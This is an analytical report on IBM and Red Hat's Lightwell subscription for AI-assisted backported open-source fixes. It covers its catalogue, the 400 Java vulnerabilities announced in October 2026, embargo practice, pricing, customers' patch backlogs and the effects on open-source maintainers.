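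### How large the catalogue is

IBM gave a total of more than 6,500 packages at the July launch, and two weeks later Krishna gave one of more than 7,500 package versions. These totals may use different units, and neither is a count of patches. One package version can contain several patches, as `2.4.rhlw-00002` does, and a version in the Validated repository may contain none. In Red Hat's demonstration about Acme Corp, "patch" instead means a change to one customer's application, which is how 14 CVEs led to 298 patches.

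IBM and Red Hat don't appear to have published a newer total. At the end of July, Red Hat mentioned "thousands of Java and Python packages", and the AWS announcement on 1 December didn't include a number.

Even the larger total is modest. IBM says it uses more than 62,000 open-source packages itself. If all 7,500 entries were different packages and IBM used every one of them, the catalogue would cover

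7,500 / 62,000 ≈ 12%

of what IBM uses. The real share is probably lower, since some entries are likely to be different versions of the same library. Still, a bank may do better than that if Red Hat started with the libraries that banks use most. The result from Lightwell Lens will tell it much more than the total.

### Java, Python and the languages still to come

The sources seem to conflict on whether Python is already covered. IBM's July launch release listed both Java and Python as covered. In October, Rudra said Python was on the roadmap, along with JavaScript and .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. Later that month, IBM's product page listed Java as the initial focus and Python, JavaScript and Go as planned additions.

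Python packages have almost certainly been available since July. Red Hat's guide of 24 July gives addresses for both a Validated and a Remediated Python repository, and Red Hat's summary of a demonstration published six days later mentions fixes for both Python and Java packages. The product page is also unreliable on what was available in October, because it still described the Clearinghouse as open only to preselected customers after IBM had opened it to others.

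Python coverage probably exists but is less extensive than Java coverage. The 400 new flaws that the companies announced in October were all in Java libraries, and Red Hat's help page gives a download address for OSV data only for Java. Rudra may have been describing plans to extend this more extensive work to Python. A company that mainly uses Python can subscribe today, but it should first check its coverage and ask how its scanner will recognise the repaired versions. Support for JavaScript, .NET and Go is only planned, and neither IBM's page nor Rudra's article gives a date.

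## The 400 Java vulnerabilities announced in October 2026

On 6 October 2026 IBM and Red Hat announced that they had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used Java libraries, and had backported the fixes to older versions. This is the main result they have published for Lightwell. It should be more informative than the size of the catalogue because it counts flaws rather than packages.

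The number is believable. By May, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 of the flaws that Mythos found in open-source projects, and Java libraries have had no special protection. Hellekson gave RedMonk a rough estimate that 60 to 70 percent of a company's software stack is open source with no commercial support, so there may be a lot of code that nobody has examined closely. It is much harder to say what the 400 flaws are and how much they matter.

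### What counts as one of the 400

IBM calls the 400 "vulnerabilities" in the headline of its release but "bugs" further down. A bug is any mistake in a program. A date library that prints the wrong weekday has a bug, but an attacker probably can't exploit it.

This may be loose wording, since security engineers often say "bug" for both. But the difference can be large, as only one of the five findings Mythos reported in curl turned out to be a vulnerability. IBM did not say who confirmed the 400 or what test a finding had to pass.

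The total also rose shortly before publication. Hall (2026), in *Lightwell Finds and Fixes 400+ Previously Unknown Java Vulnerabilities*, reports that it was 300 in the early copy of the release that Red Hat gave journalists on Friday 2 October, and 400 in the final copy that arrived on Monday morning. Hall takes the increase as proof of how quickly AI finds flaws.

It seems unlikely that another 100 flaws were found over a weekend. That would be more than 30 a day, compared with two or three a day for the 300 found between the May announcement and that Friday. It is more likely that somebody updated an old count, or that a batch of fixes had just finished testing.

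IBM and Red Hat also did not say when the work began, although Hellekson said in the release that Lightwell had dealt with the flaws "so quickly". Poireault writes that they did it since the project's launch in June, but the companies announced Lightwell in May and began selling it in July. Linuxiac's *IBM and Red Hat’s Lightwell Fixes 400+ Previously Unknown Java Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts from the May announcement, which gives just over four months. Some of the findings could be even older, because Red Hat was setting up automated scanning before Mythos came out.

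Customers, rather than IBM, may have found some of the 400 vulnerabilities. IBM says its Clearinghouse service includes checking new flaws that members report, and Duffy said the early customers had found plenty. If customers found half of the 400, the total would be much weaker evidence of how good IBM's AI is at finding flaws.

"Remediated" means that Red Hat has a repaired package, not necessarily that any customer has installed it or that the library's maintainers have accepted the fix. So the 400 can't be compared directly with the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard, which are fixes to the open-source projects themselves.

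### Which details an embargo would justify withholding

*Java library vulnerabilities* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that the companies named no libraries and gave no CVE numbers, severity ratings or time frame. An embargo justifies only some of this secrecy.

| Missing detail | Does an embargo justify leaving it out? |
|---|---|
| Library names | Yes, while a flaw is secret, because a name tells attackers where to look |
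| CVE numbers | Only partly, because a reserved number with no description gives little away |
| Severity ratings | Not for totals, such as how many of the 400 are critical |
| Time frame | No |

Anthropic's dashboard gives totals without revealing unpatched flaws, and IBM could publish similar totals without helping attackers. It could also say how many libraries contain the 400 flaws. A bank that uses ten affected libraries has far less testing to do if each library needs one new package with several fixes than if the fixes arrive one by one.

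The embargo argument also gets weaker with time. Red Hat's general policy is to prefer embargoes of less than 45 days. Suppose that the companies found the 400 at a steady rate over the 131 days from the May announcement to 6 October. The share that was already more than 45 days old would be

(131 − 45) / 131 ≈ 66%

or about 260 flaws. Even with a 90-day deadline like the one that Anthropic normally uses, about 125 would have been old enough to publish. The real numbers could be lower if Lightwell found most of the flaws in September, and IBM and Red Hat haven't said that the general policy applies to Lightwell. If it does, the newest of the 400 would have reached 45 days on 20 November.

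Once a flaw is public, there is no reason to hide the library's name. An ordinary IBM security bulletin, for example, identifies a flaw in Netty, a Java library for network communication, as CVE-2026-33871. It explains that an outsider can overload a server by flooding it with a particular kind of message, and that versions 4.1.132.Final and 4.2.10.Final fix the problem. A bank can then check which version it uses and decide what to do.

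Outsiders can search for new CVE records and changes to Java libraries, but it would be difficult to match them to the 400 vulnerabilities. CVE records don't have to credit the people who found the flaw. Red Hat's engineers were also sending fixes to Java projects long before Lightwell existed, so a fix by one of them could easily be unrelated to the programme. The simplest solution would be for Red Hat to publish a list linking each of the 400 to its CVE and upstream fix as the embargoes end.

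Such a list might not cover every flaw. Red Hat originally described an "upstream-always mandate" to submit every fix to the original project. In October the companies promised this only for "applicable" fixes. The change may be sensible, because a flaw that exists only in version 2.4 of a library needs no fix in version 3.1. But they didn't define "applicable" or say how many of the 400 qualify. If most of the flaws are also in current releases, everyone outside Lightwell who uses those libraries is exposed until the maintainers publish a fix.

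### Can AI agents combine minor flaws into a serious attack?

IBM justifies this work by arguing that AI agents are becoming able to combine "several lower-risk software weaknesses" into a more serious attack. Hellekson said that "one small crack is all it takes to chain an attack together". Many of the 400 vulnerabilities are probably minor, since IBM would hardly need this argument if most were critical.

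An attacker can chain together flaws that are not enough individually to take over a system. One flaw might reveal the name of a private folder, a second might let an outsider save a file there, and a third might make the program run any file in that folder. Using all three in that order would give the attacker control of the system. The usual severity score, CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System), runs from 0 to 10 and normally rates each flaw separately, so all three could get modest scores.

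People have always been able to do this, but it takes patience. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of flaws. An application with *n* flaws has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs:

20 flaws: 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs

10 flaws: 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs

Nearly all of these pairs of flaws are useless to an attacker, and a person would soon get bored of checking them, but an AI agent can keep trying. Defenders benefit too, because fixing half of the flaws removes about three-quarters of the pairs.

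Still, a defender can stop a chain by fixing any one of its flaws. In the example, fixing the flaw that lets outsiders save a file would be enough. A bank that knew which flaws attackers could reach from the internet might get most of the benefit by fixing those first. IBM's approach of fixing everything makes more sense if nobody can predict which flaws attackers will be able to combine, and if each fix takes little work with AI.

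There is good evidence that attackers combine flaws. In May 2025 the software company Ivanti disclosed that attackers had used two flaws together against a small number of customers of its product for managing mobile phones. One flaw, rated 5.3, let an outsider get past the login check, and the other, rated 7.2, let a logged-in user run code. Together they let an outsider run code without logging in. Ivanti traced both flaws to open-source libraries inside the product, so the case is quite close to those Lightwell is meant to prevent. But 7.2 counts as high severity, so only one was a lower-risk flaw.

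Attackers have also used flaws with low scores more recently. Alum (2026), in *This week's exploited flaws scored low on CVSS*, lists four from around the start of November: a flaw rated 2.7 in ESXi, which runs virtual machines, one rated 4.3 in an Ivanti product, one rated "Low" in WordPress, and one in Drupal that had no score yet. Alum calls the Ivanti flaw a "link", which suggests that it was part of a chain. The sample is small and comes from a company that sells security monitoring, and Alum picked the cases to make a point, but they do show that a low score doesn't guarantee safety.

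The evidence about AI agents is less direct. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step simulated attacks. An agent that can plan such an attack can probably also combine flaws, but a network attack may use a stolen password or a badly configured server and need not involve several minor flaws in code. Neither Ivanti's case nor Alum's list is evidence that an AI agent built the chain. IBM's claim is plausible, and waiting for a disaster to confirm it would be unwise, but the October release didn't include an example.

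Past experience also suggests that attackers will ignore most of the 400. At the 0.26% rate that Red Hat reported for 2024, they would use about one:

400 × 0.0026 ≈ 1

AI could greatly raise the rate at which attackers exploit vulnerabilities, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will exploit. But a bank with months of patches waiting still has to decide which to install first.

### IBM's advice on what to fix first

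IBM published a report on this subject on 15 October, nine days after announcing the 400 vulnerabilities. According to *Open-source security rests on understanding risks, scaling fixes* (Geller, 2026), the report is the first in a series that draws on the Clearinghouse's work, and IBM intends it to help maintainers and companies understand risks across open-source software.

IBM's main advice is that "finding a vulnerability is only the start". It says a security team should then assess the risk, decide whether it needs to act, find a usable fix and apply it to the affected software. IBM also wants developers to coordinate their security work because many projects depend on one another.

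This is sensible, but it fits a little awkwardly with the announcement of the 400 vulnerabilities. If a team should decide whether each flaw needs action, then some flaws presumably don't. To decide, a customer would need to know at least how severe a flaw is and how an attacker could reach it. Clearinghouse members may get these details privately, but the public announcement said only that the flaws had been found and fixed.

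Organisations would also need more than a severity score to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. *GLM-5.2*, an episode of IBM's security podcast, discusses a new directive from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that replaces CVSS severity scores with four variables for setting priorities. CISA's directives bind federal agencies, not banks, but they often influence other organisations. Red Hat already weighs exploitability and reach alongside severity when it chooses fixes for the Lightwell Network.

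Those criteria and the argument about chains can lead to different choices. A minor flaw in a library that almost every bank uses might deserve an early fix because it could be part of many chains, while the same flaw in a library that runs only on an isolated internal system could probably wait. IBM could make its case much stronger by showing how it ranked a few of the 400 flaws, choosing ones that are already public.

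### How an outsider could check the 400

Even complete CVE records would not show how good the fixes are. At the 20–40% error rate from Team Atlanta's experiments, 80 to 160 of 400 patches would be wrong, though Red Hat's human validation should lower that number.

IBM would not have to reveal everything to settle this. It could give an outside security firm a random sample of the flaws and patches under a confidentiality agreement, much as Anthropic has outside firms check its findings. For each flaw in the sample, the firm would need:

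- the original code and an input that triggers the flaw, to confirm that the flaw is real and that an attacker could use it
- the patched code, to look for other routes to the same flaw and for features that the patch has broken
- the date of the discovery and any earlier reports, to confirm that the flaw was new

Fifty cases would be enough for a useful estimate. If the firm found that 45 of the 50 were real, new and correctly fixed, the share for all 400 would probably be between about 80% and 95%. IBM could publish that result without naming any of the libraries.

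It is worth checking whether the flaws were new, because several companies are now scanning the same popular libraries. Anthropic has found many duplicates among its own reports, and two companies that use similar AI models on the same code will probably find some of the same flaws. "Previously unknown" may only mean that no public record of a flaw existed when Lightwell found it, and somebody else could have already reported it to the maintainers.

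## The subscription business and who can use it

Red Hat makes its money from software that anyone can use for free. Its best-known product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, is an operating system made of open-source code, and free rebuilds such as AlmaLinux offer nearly the same thing. Customers pay Red Hat to choose a set of packages, test that they run together, and support each major version for about ten years, which includes backporting security fixes. If something breaks, the customer can call someone who has to respond within an agreed time.

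This suits companies that dislike change. Brown, Red Hat's revenue chief, says the traditional customer bought a subscription, locked down a certified version and tried "never to touch it again".

The subscription model also suits IBM. Red Hat's revenue grew 11% in the second quarter of 2026, while IBM's total revenue grew 1%, according to IBM (2026). Kavanaugh told investors that customers usually pay for subscriptions from operating budgets, so these sales were largely unaffected by the pressure on large capital purchases that hurt IBM's results that quarter.

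*IBM and Red Hat Bet $5B*, by the analyst firm Futurum, describes Lightwell as Red Hat's subscription model extended from the operating system to the tree of dependencies above it. The Stack also sees the method as what Red Hat "has always done", but considers the move into independent libraries a real departure. Red Hat decides which versions to support in its own Linux, whereas Lightwell has to support versions that customers chose years ago, and they did not all choose the same ones.

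The cheaper Lightwell subscription, Network, includes less service. Customers get tested builds and continuing maintenance, but no promised date for a fix and no help installing it.

### A million dollars a year

IBM and Red Hat do not appear to publish a price list. Red Hat's product page directs buyers to its sales team, and the price on AWS Marketplace is also agreed privately. But Krishna said on the July earnings call that "clients can subscribe to Lightwell for a million dollars per year", according to Benzinga's automated *Transcript* (2026).

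He was describing access to repaired and validated packages, so the million-dollar figure probably refers to the Network. He did not say whether it is the minimum, the list price or a typical contract, or whether the price rises with the number of packages or applications. The Clearinghouse presumably costs more because it includes everything in the Network.

A million dollars would be a minor expense for a large bank, but 2% of annual sales for a manufacturer that sells $50 million a year. The manufacturer may well depend on the same old Java libraries as the bank. IBM gives the fixes free to some universities and charities, so smaller businesses seem to be the worst placed to afford them. IBM could offer them cheaper deals privately, but there is no public sign of a cheaper tier.

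### What IBM has told investors

On the same call, Krishna said Lightwell had opened up a market worth several billion dollars. When an analyst asked for more detail, he said it was "early days" and that the total might turn out to be "5 or 10 or 15" billion. At a million dollars per customer per year, that would take:

$5 billion / $1 million = 5,000 customers

$15 billion / $1 million = 15,000 customers

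If every company in the Fortune 1000, a list of the biggest US companies by revenue, paid $1 million, the total would be $1 billion, a fifth of Krishna's lowest figure. To reach $5 billion, suppliers would need thousands of customers outside that list or much bigger contracts.

Krishna set a more modest immediate target, saying IBM would measure itself by how many hundreds of clients it signed up "over the first many months". He expects each new client to help IBM attract more by showing it which repairs companies want.

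Three hundred clients at a million dollars each would bring in $300 million a year, adding about 1.2% to the $24.6 billion of annual recurring revenue in IBM's software business. At an assumed $100,000 each, 20,000 engineers would cost $2 billion a year, and IBM would need 2,000 clients at the same price to cover that. IBM may expect far more clients, plan to charge some of them far more, have fewer than 20,000 engineers working on Lightwell, or be willing to lose money for several years.

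IBM's second-quarter results could not show how Lightwell was selling, because the quarter ended on 30 June and it went on sale on 8 July. IBM instead reported the catalogue's 7,500 package versions, which its release called "open source patches". Krishna said the total left out about 30,000 packages that IBM already maintains as part of products such as Linux and OpenShift, Red Hat's platform for running applications.

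The third quarter was the first with Lightwell on the market. IBM (2026) announced on 21 October that it had beaten expectations, and it raised its forecast for the year's free cash flow. The higher forecast makes it seem even less likely that Lightwell is adding much to IBM's spending in 2026. *IBM’s Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off* (Kovar, 2026) reported that growth in Red Hat's bookings, the value of newly signed contracts, had returned to the high teens in percentage terms. Some of those contracts may have been for Lightwell, but Krishna linked the demand to companies modernising their applications for AI.

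IBM does not appear to have disclosed Lightwell's revenue or its number of paying customers for either quarter. IBM would probably want investors to know if it had already signed up several hundred clients, but five months is a short time for a bank to approve a new supplier.

The share price is not much help either. Governor gave no figure for the rise he mentioned after the May announcement. Krishna's July letter, published by IBM, presented Lightwell as a response to "an unprecedented opportunity", but the shares plunged as investors reacted to the letter's warning about the quarter. They rose slightly after the full results, which Visible Alpha (2026) attributes to investors accepting that the missing deals were delayed rather than lost. Both movements had far more to do with mainframes than with Lightwell.

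### Repairing a library, waiting or paying

Suppose the bank still runs version 2.4 of the archive library and cannot upgrade. It can repair the library on its own, wait for the maintainers to do it, or pay for Lightwell.

Some engineers prefer the first option. Hellekson told RedMonk that Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, which IBM now owns, is a big fan of "vendoring". This means copying a dependency's source code into your own project and taking responsibility for any problems in it. The bank gets full control and doesn't have to tell anyone about the flaw, but it has to maintain its fix "forever", as Gracely told Cyber Magazine (2026).

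Waiting requires nothing from the bank at first. But if the maintainers do respond, they will probably fix version 3.1, and the bank will still have to upgrade or backport the fix.

| | Repair it privately | Wait for upstream | Pay for Lightwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | Engineers' time and AI use | None | About $1 million a year, by Krishna's figure |
| Who writes the fix | The bank | The maintainers, if they have time | Red Hat |
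| Who maintains it in 2.4 | The bank | Usually nobody | Red Hat |
| Who tests and installs it | The bank | The bank | The bank |
| Main risk | The bank gets the repair wrong | Attackers arrive first | The catalogue lacks the package |

The best choice depends largely on how many fixes the bank would use. Suppose an engineer costs the bank $250,000 a year, works 50 weeks and needs a week to write and check each backport. A million dollars would pay for four engineers, who could produce

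4 × 50 = 200 backports a year

at $5,000 each. On these invented numbers, Lightwell is cheaper only if the bank uses more than 200 of its fixes a year. A company with one modest application would probably use fewer, since half of the codebases that Black Duck audited had 78 or fewer known vulnerabilities. A bank with hundreds of applications could easily need more than 200, provided that Red Hat's catalogue covers its libraries.

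AI also makes the do-it-yourself option cheaper, because a large bank can buy access to good models. If those models cut the time for each backport from a week to a day, the same four engineers could produce 1,000 backports, and Lightwell would have to supply more than that to be worth the money. A successful task in DARPA's competition cost about $152, so most of the expense now likely comes from checking and maintaining patches. Red Hat can spread that work over all its customers, which seems a more lasting advantage than having the AI.

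A subscriber also becomes dependent on Red Hat. If the bank cancelled after five years, it would still be running version 2.4, by then even further behind the current release, and would need another source of fixes. A bank can also upgrade the software that is easy to upgrade and pay for fixes to the rest.

### Why some customers should wait before joining

When Lightwell went on sale, IBM's chief commercial officer, Rob Thomas, promised in the launch release that companies could install its fixes "with no retooling or disruption". Writing for Red Hat in September, Hellekson was much more cautious, calling Lightwell a "data firehose" that could overwhelm a company whose processes are not ready for it.

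He gives the example of a company that receives a certified fix within 24 hours but needs six to nine months to put it into production, leaving it "still exposed" throughout. He advises organisations to reconsider how they work if deploying a fix takes them more than a couple of weeks. If complex companies take 40 to 90 days, as estimated, that advice would apply to most of Lightwell's natural customers.

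A simple queue shows how joining could make matters worse. Suppose a bank can install 100 patches a month, 100 new ones arrive each month and 600 are already waiting. Each new patch waits six months. If Lightwell adds another 20 a month, the backlog after a year is

600 + (12 × 20) = 840

and the wait is 8.4 months.

The result would be different if Lightwell's backports replaced difficult upgrades that were already in the queue. Backports need less testing, so the bank might manage 125 patches a month. With 100 still arriving, the backlog would fall to

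600 − (12 × 25) = 300

and the wait to 2.4 months. So Hellekson's warning probably applies more to newly discovered flaws, such as the 400 announced in October, than to backports for flaws the bank already knew about. The new flaws were in the bank's software all along, of course, even though its queue did not show them.

Hellekson suggests joining in three stages. A company would first use the Network to learn what its software contains. Next, it would automate its testing and shorten its approvals, which would also let it undo a bad change quickly. It would move to the Clearinghouse and submit flaws of its own only after that.

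This is good advice, but many of the companies that would gain the most from backports, because they have the most old software, are also slow to install anything. If IBM signs up hundreds of clients as quickly as Krishna wants, some will probably pay for fixes they cannot use for months.

### Services for companies that cannot patch quickly

Mark Hughes, who runs IBM Consulting's cybersecurity business, said "the answer isn't to just patch everything faster" (Constantin, 2026, *IBM Consulting's cyber chief tells companies to assume failure*). He said AI has made flaws "incredibly easy" to find, but repairs still depend on testing and on engineers who understand the system.

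He was speaking after a run of outages in the United States. Bank chief executives and the National Security Agency told Congress that rushed patches for AI-found flaws had caused them, according to a Washington Sun report that Constantin cites. The Trump administration denies that the outages are linked, and Hughes did not comment on them. Whatever caused these outages, a bank that cuts testing short to install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw may take down its own payment system.

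IBM, Red Hat and their partners sell services to slower customers. Hicks told Millward that Deloitte and IBM Consulting can help companies that do not know how to scan their software or where their problems are. Red Hat offers consultants to connect Lightwell to a customer's systems, account managers to advise on vulnerabilities, and training for the customer's staff. Governor expected "a little bit of consulting" to be necessary and noted that consulting is one of IBM's strengths.

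Hellekson's article is slightly inconsistent on this point. He writes that account managers and consulting contracts cannot keep up with the number of patches by hand, then recommends Red Hat's account managers and consultants. He probably means that they should help the customer automate the work rather than do it patch by patch. Even so, a company with a long backlog should budget for more than the subscription, and the sellers stand to gain from concluding that it needs help.

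IBM probably stands to gain more from the subscriptions than from consulting. In the second quarter, its gross margin was 82.6% in software and 28.9% in consulting. Lightwell may have a lower margin than IBM's other software because it needs so many engineers, but IBM can sell the same repaired package many times, unlike an hour of consulting.

A subscription or a consultant cannot immediately protect a company that needs six months to install a fix. The virtual patching that IBM and Red Hat offer with Palo Alto Networks is meant to give such companies more time. They will need it because, as Danen told Willing, they may have to patch "tomorrow and the day after" on top of their normal schedule. A network filter can be installed without changing the application, but it stops only the attacks it recognises, and the application keeps using the flawed library.

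## What Lightwell means for open-source maintainers

Lightwell's subscribers pay Red Hat to repair flawed libraries. The maintainers of those libraries have no such arrangement, and they have to review whatever Red Hat sends. By the time Lightwell went on sale, AI tools were already producing more vulnerability reports than many maintainers could check.

Even Google, which has paid staff to handle vulnerability reports, could not keep up with them. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of new vulnerabilities through the reward programme for its own open-source software, which includes the Go programming language and the Angular web framework. The programme had paid between $100 and $31,337 per report since 2022. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Google as saying that automated submissions had risen sharply, "the vast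 majority of which are not valid". *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) adds that the reports overwhelmed open-source maintainers as well as Google's engineers. Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain and has promised an update on the rest in early 2027.

Volunteers have far less time than Google. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now get hundreds at once. If each takes a maintainer two to eight hours, as he suggested, 100 reports would take

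100 × 2 = 200 hours at best

100 × 8 = 800 hours at worst

or 5 to 20 weeks of full-time work.

Invalid reports also take time. Seth Larson, who sorts security reports for several projects, wrote in a post quoted by ITPro that AI-written ones "appear at first glance to be potentially legitimate", so somebody has to refute them. The quality may be improving. According to ThreatCluster's *Increased AI-Generated Security Reports Overwhelm Open Source Maintainers*, a summary of an article in The Register, Daniel Stenberg of curl now sees far fewer worthless reports and many more credible ones. That is good for security but perhaps not for his workload, because he can't quickly dismiss credible reports, and many valid ones don't describe a serious flaw.

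The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source projects, stopped paying before Google did. It stopped taking submissions at the end of March, according to Heise's *Due to AI*. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its payments and now accepts only reports that the sender has checked by hand and can support with screenshots. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, the Internet Bug Bounty said that its purpose was both "discovery and remediation" and that it was rethinking its incentives. Google is pointing researchers to a separate programme that pays for security improvements.

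Paying people to find flaws makes little sense when AI finds them cheaply and nobody has time to fix them. Lightwell writes fixes, so it should help maintainers more than another stream of reports would, though how much it helps depends on who is still maintaining each project and can receive the fixes.

### Projects with active maintainers

In the archive library example, the bank runs version 2.4, the current release is 3.1, and both have the flaw. Suppose several people maintain the library and answer their email.

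IBM and Red Hat plan to tell maintainers about the flaws their engineers find, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). So these maintainers should hear about the flaw privately during the embargo and get a proposed fix for 3.1. Red Hat publicly submits the fix after paying members have had a chance to install their own version. IBM says it submits fixes "for review and acceptance", so the maintainers can reject the patch or write a better one.

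Red Hat normally offers its changes to an outside project before including them in its own version, according to *What does Red Hat do in Open source?*, a third-party page that appears to reproduce the company's guidelines. Matt Hicks, Red Hat's chief executive, told Millward that the company now has to "reverse this a bit".

A good patch saves maintainers from writing one, but they still have to understand the flaw and check the repair. Jason Brooks, a manager in Red Hat's open-source office, argues in RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026) that writing code may now take almost no effort, but getting another person to accept it still takes a lot. His colleague Brian Proffitt's teams are adding "human speed bumps" to projects, such as forms that ask whether AI wrote a patch and what the prompt was. Both also defend a maintainer's right to say no. Red Hat, which plans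 to send out large numbers of AI-written patches, sponsored the interview, but these comments do little to promote that plan. It would be reasonable to expect Lightwell's engineers to fill in the same forms, though IBM and Red Hat don't appear to have said whether they will.

If maintainers spent two to eight hours on each of the 400 flaws announced in October, the total would be 800 to 3,200 hours. The real number is probably lower, because a tested patch should shorten the work and Red Hat may not send patches for all 400 upstream. The work would be manageable if it were spread over many well-staffed projects.

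### Projects with one overloaded volunteer

If a single volunteer maintained the library in the evenings, Red Hat would send the same private notice and patch at the same stage. But the volunteer would have to review the patch alone and might take months to get to it.

The bank is protected in the meantime because Red Hat maintains the fix until upstream accepts one. Other users of the library are more exposed. An embargo eventually ends even if the volunteer hasn't published a repaired release, and both users and attackers would then know about the flaw. If Red Hat has posted its patch publicly by then, a capable company could apply it to its own copy, but most would wait for the official release.

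This volunteer needs another reviewer more than another patch. IBM lists "upstream co-maintenance" among the jobs of its 20,000 engineers, which suggests that some of them will share the routine work of running a project. The Stack reported that Badani, Red Hat's product chief, has also raised this possibility. That help could be Lightwell's most valuable contribution to small projects, but IBM has not said how many projects its engineers have joined.

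A volunteer also has reason to be careful about such offers. In 2024 a developer discovered a back door in xz, a compression tool with one exhausted maintainer. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years sending useful patches, become a co-maintainer and then added the back door. An engineer with a Red Hat email address is much easier to verify than a stranger with a made-up name, but accepting the help would still give a large company influence over the project.

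### Abandoned projects

If a library has no maintainer, Red Hat can post a patch on the project's public page, but nobody there will review it or publish a new release. Only Red Hat's engineers and any customers who test the fix will check it.

Lightwell probably helps its subscribers most, and everyone else least, when a library has been abandoned. According to RedMonk, fixes go upstream only "where a maintainer still exists". For an abandoned library, Red Hat's promise to maintain the fix would last as long as it offers the service. Companies outside the programme would have to find the patch and build the library themselves, or switch to a different library.

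Disclosure is also more awkward for a dead library. If Red Hat publishes the details, attackers learn about a flaw that has no official public fix. If it stays silent, other users won't know to stop using the library. The best solution would be for Red Hat to publish a repaired version that anyone can download, under a new name if necessary. Red Hat would then own a fork, which Badani says the company wants to avoid. It would also be giving away part of what Lightwell sells, though that seems a small loss when the flaw is serious.

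### What "applicable" leaves out

Since October, Red Hat's "upstream-always" rule has covered only "applicable" fixes. The archive library shows what that undefined word could exclude.

| Where the flaw is | What upstream can use | What a non-subscriber on 2.4 can do |
|---|---|---|
| In both 2.4 and 3.1 | A fix for 3.1 | Upgrade, or backport the public fix |
| Only in 2.4, which upstream still supports | A fix for 2.4 | Install the next 2.x release |
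| Only in 2.4, which upstream has dropped | Probably nothing | Upgrade, if anyone tells them to |

In the first case, Red Hat can fully keep its promise by giving the maintainers a patch for 3.1, without giving the public the repaired 2.4 that the bank paid for. That version stays in Red Hat's repository. There is a legitimate reason for this, since maintainers sometimes won't fix these old versions at all, as Rudra notes.

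The last case is the most troubling because a company without a subscription might keep using 2.4, unaware of the flaw. Red Hat could help by publishing a CVE and the source of its patch after the embargo, even if the maintainers have no use for either. The work is already done, so this would cost very little. Red Hat might lose some sales, but a bank that wants tested and signed files would still have a reason to subscribe.

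### Is it fair that subscribers get fixes first?

The main objection to Lightwell can be set out in four steps:

1. Subscribers and non-subscribers depend on the same code.
2. When Red Hat repairs a flaw in it, subscribers get the fix first.
3. Everyone else stays vulnerable until the public release.
4. So subscribers are buying safety from a flaw in shared code, at the expense of those who don't pay.

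The first three are largely true. Paying members get fixes first, and Pogorelec writes that companies outside the programme have to wait for the public release, "whenever disclosure allows it". The disagreement is about whether this early access harms anyone else.

Red Hat's defenders can reply that many of these fixes would not exist without subscribers, so other users get them late rather than never. Gunnar Hellekson, who runs Lightwell, told RedMonk that it seemed like "a win win in kind of every direction", because the company is paid to solve the problem and open source becomes a little safer.

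This reply works well for an obscure library that nobody else would have examined, but less well for popular ones, which Anthropic and others are also scanning. It also defends charging for fixes, which isn't quite the same as giving subscribers early access to them. Banks pay mainly for backports to versions they can't upgrade from, and Red Hat has sold backports of publicly known fixes for decades. Red Hat could probably release the fix for 3.1 to everyone on the day it delivers the repaired 2.4 and still have a business.

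To see who gains from the delay, suppose Red Hat learns of the flaw on day 0 and has a fix on day 10. Suppose also that the flaw and the upstream fix become public at the same time, and that every company needs 15 days to install a fix.

| Days with the flaw still in place | Everyone gets the fix on day 10 | Subscribers get it on day 10, everyone else on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber, while the flaw is secret | 10 | 25 |
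| Subscriber, after it is public | 15 | 0 |
| Non-subscriber, while the flaw is secret | 10 | 30 |
| Non-subscriber, after it is public | 15 | 15 |

The delay spares subscribers the 15 most dangerous days. Non-subscribers still face those 15 days, after first having the flaw for another 20. Those 20 days are usually harmless because attackers don't know about the flaw, but an attacker may find it with an AI scanner or learn of it from a leak or the repaired file.

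The objection is partly right. Non-subscribers are better off than if nobody had found the flaw, but slightly worse off than if Red Hat had released the fix to everyone at once. Some of them also benefit indirectly, since their savings are safer if their bank subscribes. Part of the delay may be necessary because the maintainers need time to prepare a proper release.

Hicks argues for "smaller trusted circles" on security rather than financial grounds, saying that AI has made disclosed flaws too easy to exploit. He also told Millward that fixes still have to go upstream, which he called "the only way I think open source sustains".

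He is probably right that fewer people should know about a flaw before a fix is ready, but that doesn't mean early notice should go to those who pay. The private linux-distros mailing list already gives makers of Linux systems early warning of flaws. Members qualify by maintaining a widely used system, and volunteer-run Debian gets the same notice as Red Hat. The list normally limits embargoes to 14 days, and members then release their fixes to their users, who in Debian's case pay nothing.

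Lightwell could adopt a similar limit. Without one, Red Hat has a conflict of interest, because it has a large say in how long the head start lasts and a longer head start makes the subscription more valuable. There is no evidence that Red Hat has delayed a fix for this reason, but a published limit would make that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

IBM and Red Hat have eased the problem a little by giving Lightwell's fixes free to some universities and non-profit organisations. Hicks said in a statement carried by I-Connect007 that this would strengthen those institutions and the open-source communities they depend on. The free access doesn't help a small manufacturer, or a hospital that can't afford a subscription.

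In *IBM's $5 Billion Bet on Open Source Security* (2026), technology licensing lawyer Heather Meeker describes Lightwell as an attempt to turn a public good into a commercial service, and warns that companies could come to depend on IBM's approval before they install a fix. Meeker accepts that a gatekeeper may be a "necessary evil" if companies would otherwise abandon open source for proprietary software, and thinks Lightwell is less likely to become a bottleneck if IBM works openly and has real competitors.

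### Can a subscriber pass a patch on?

A bank might want to share the repaired version 2.4 of the library with a company that hasn't paid. Whether it may do so depends on the library's licence, the bank's contract with Red Hat and any embargo.

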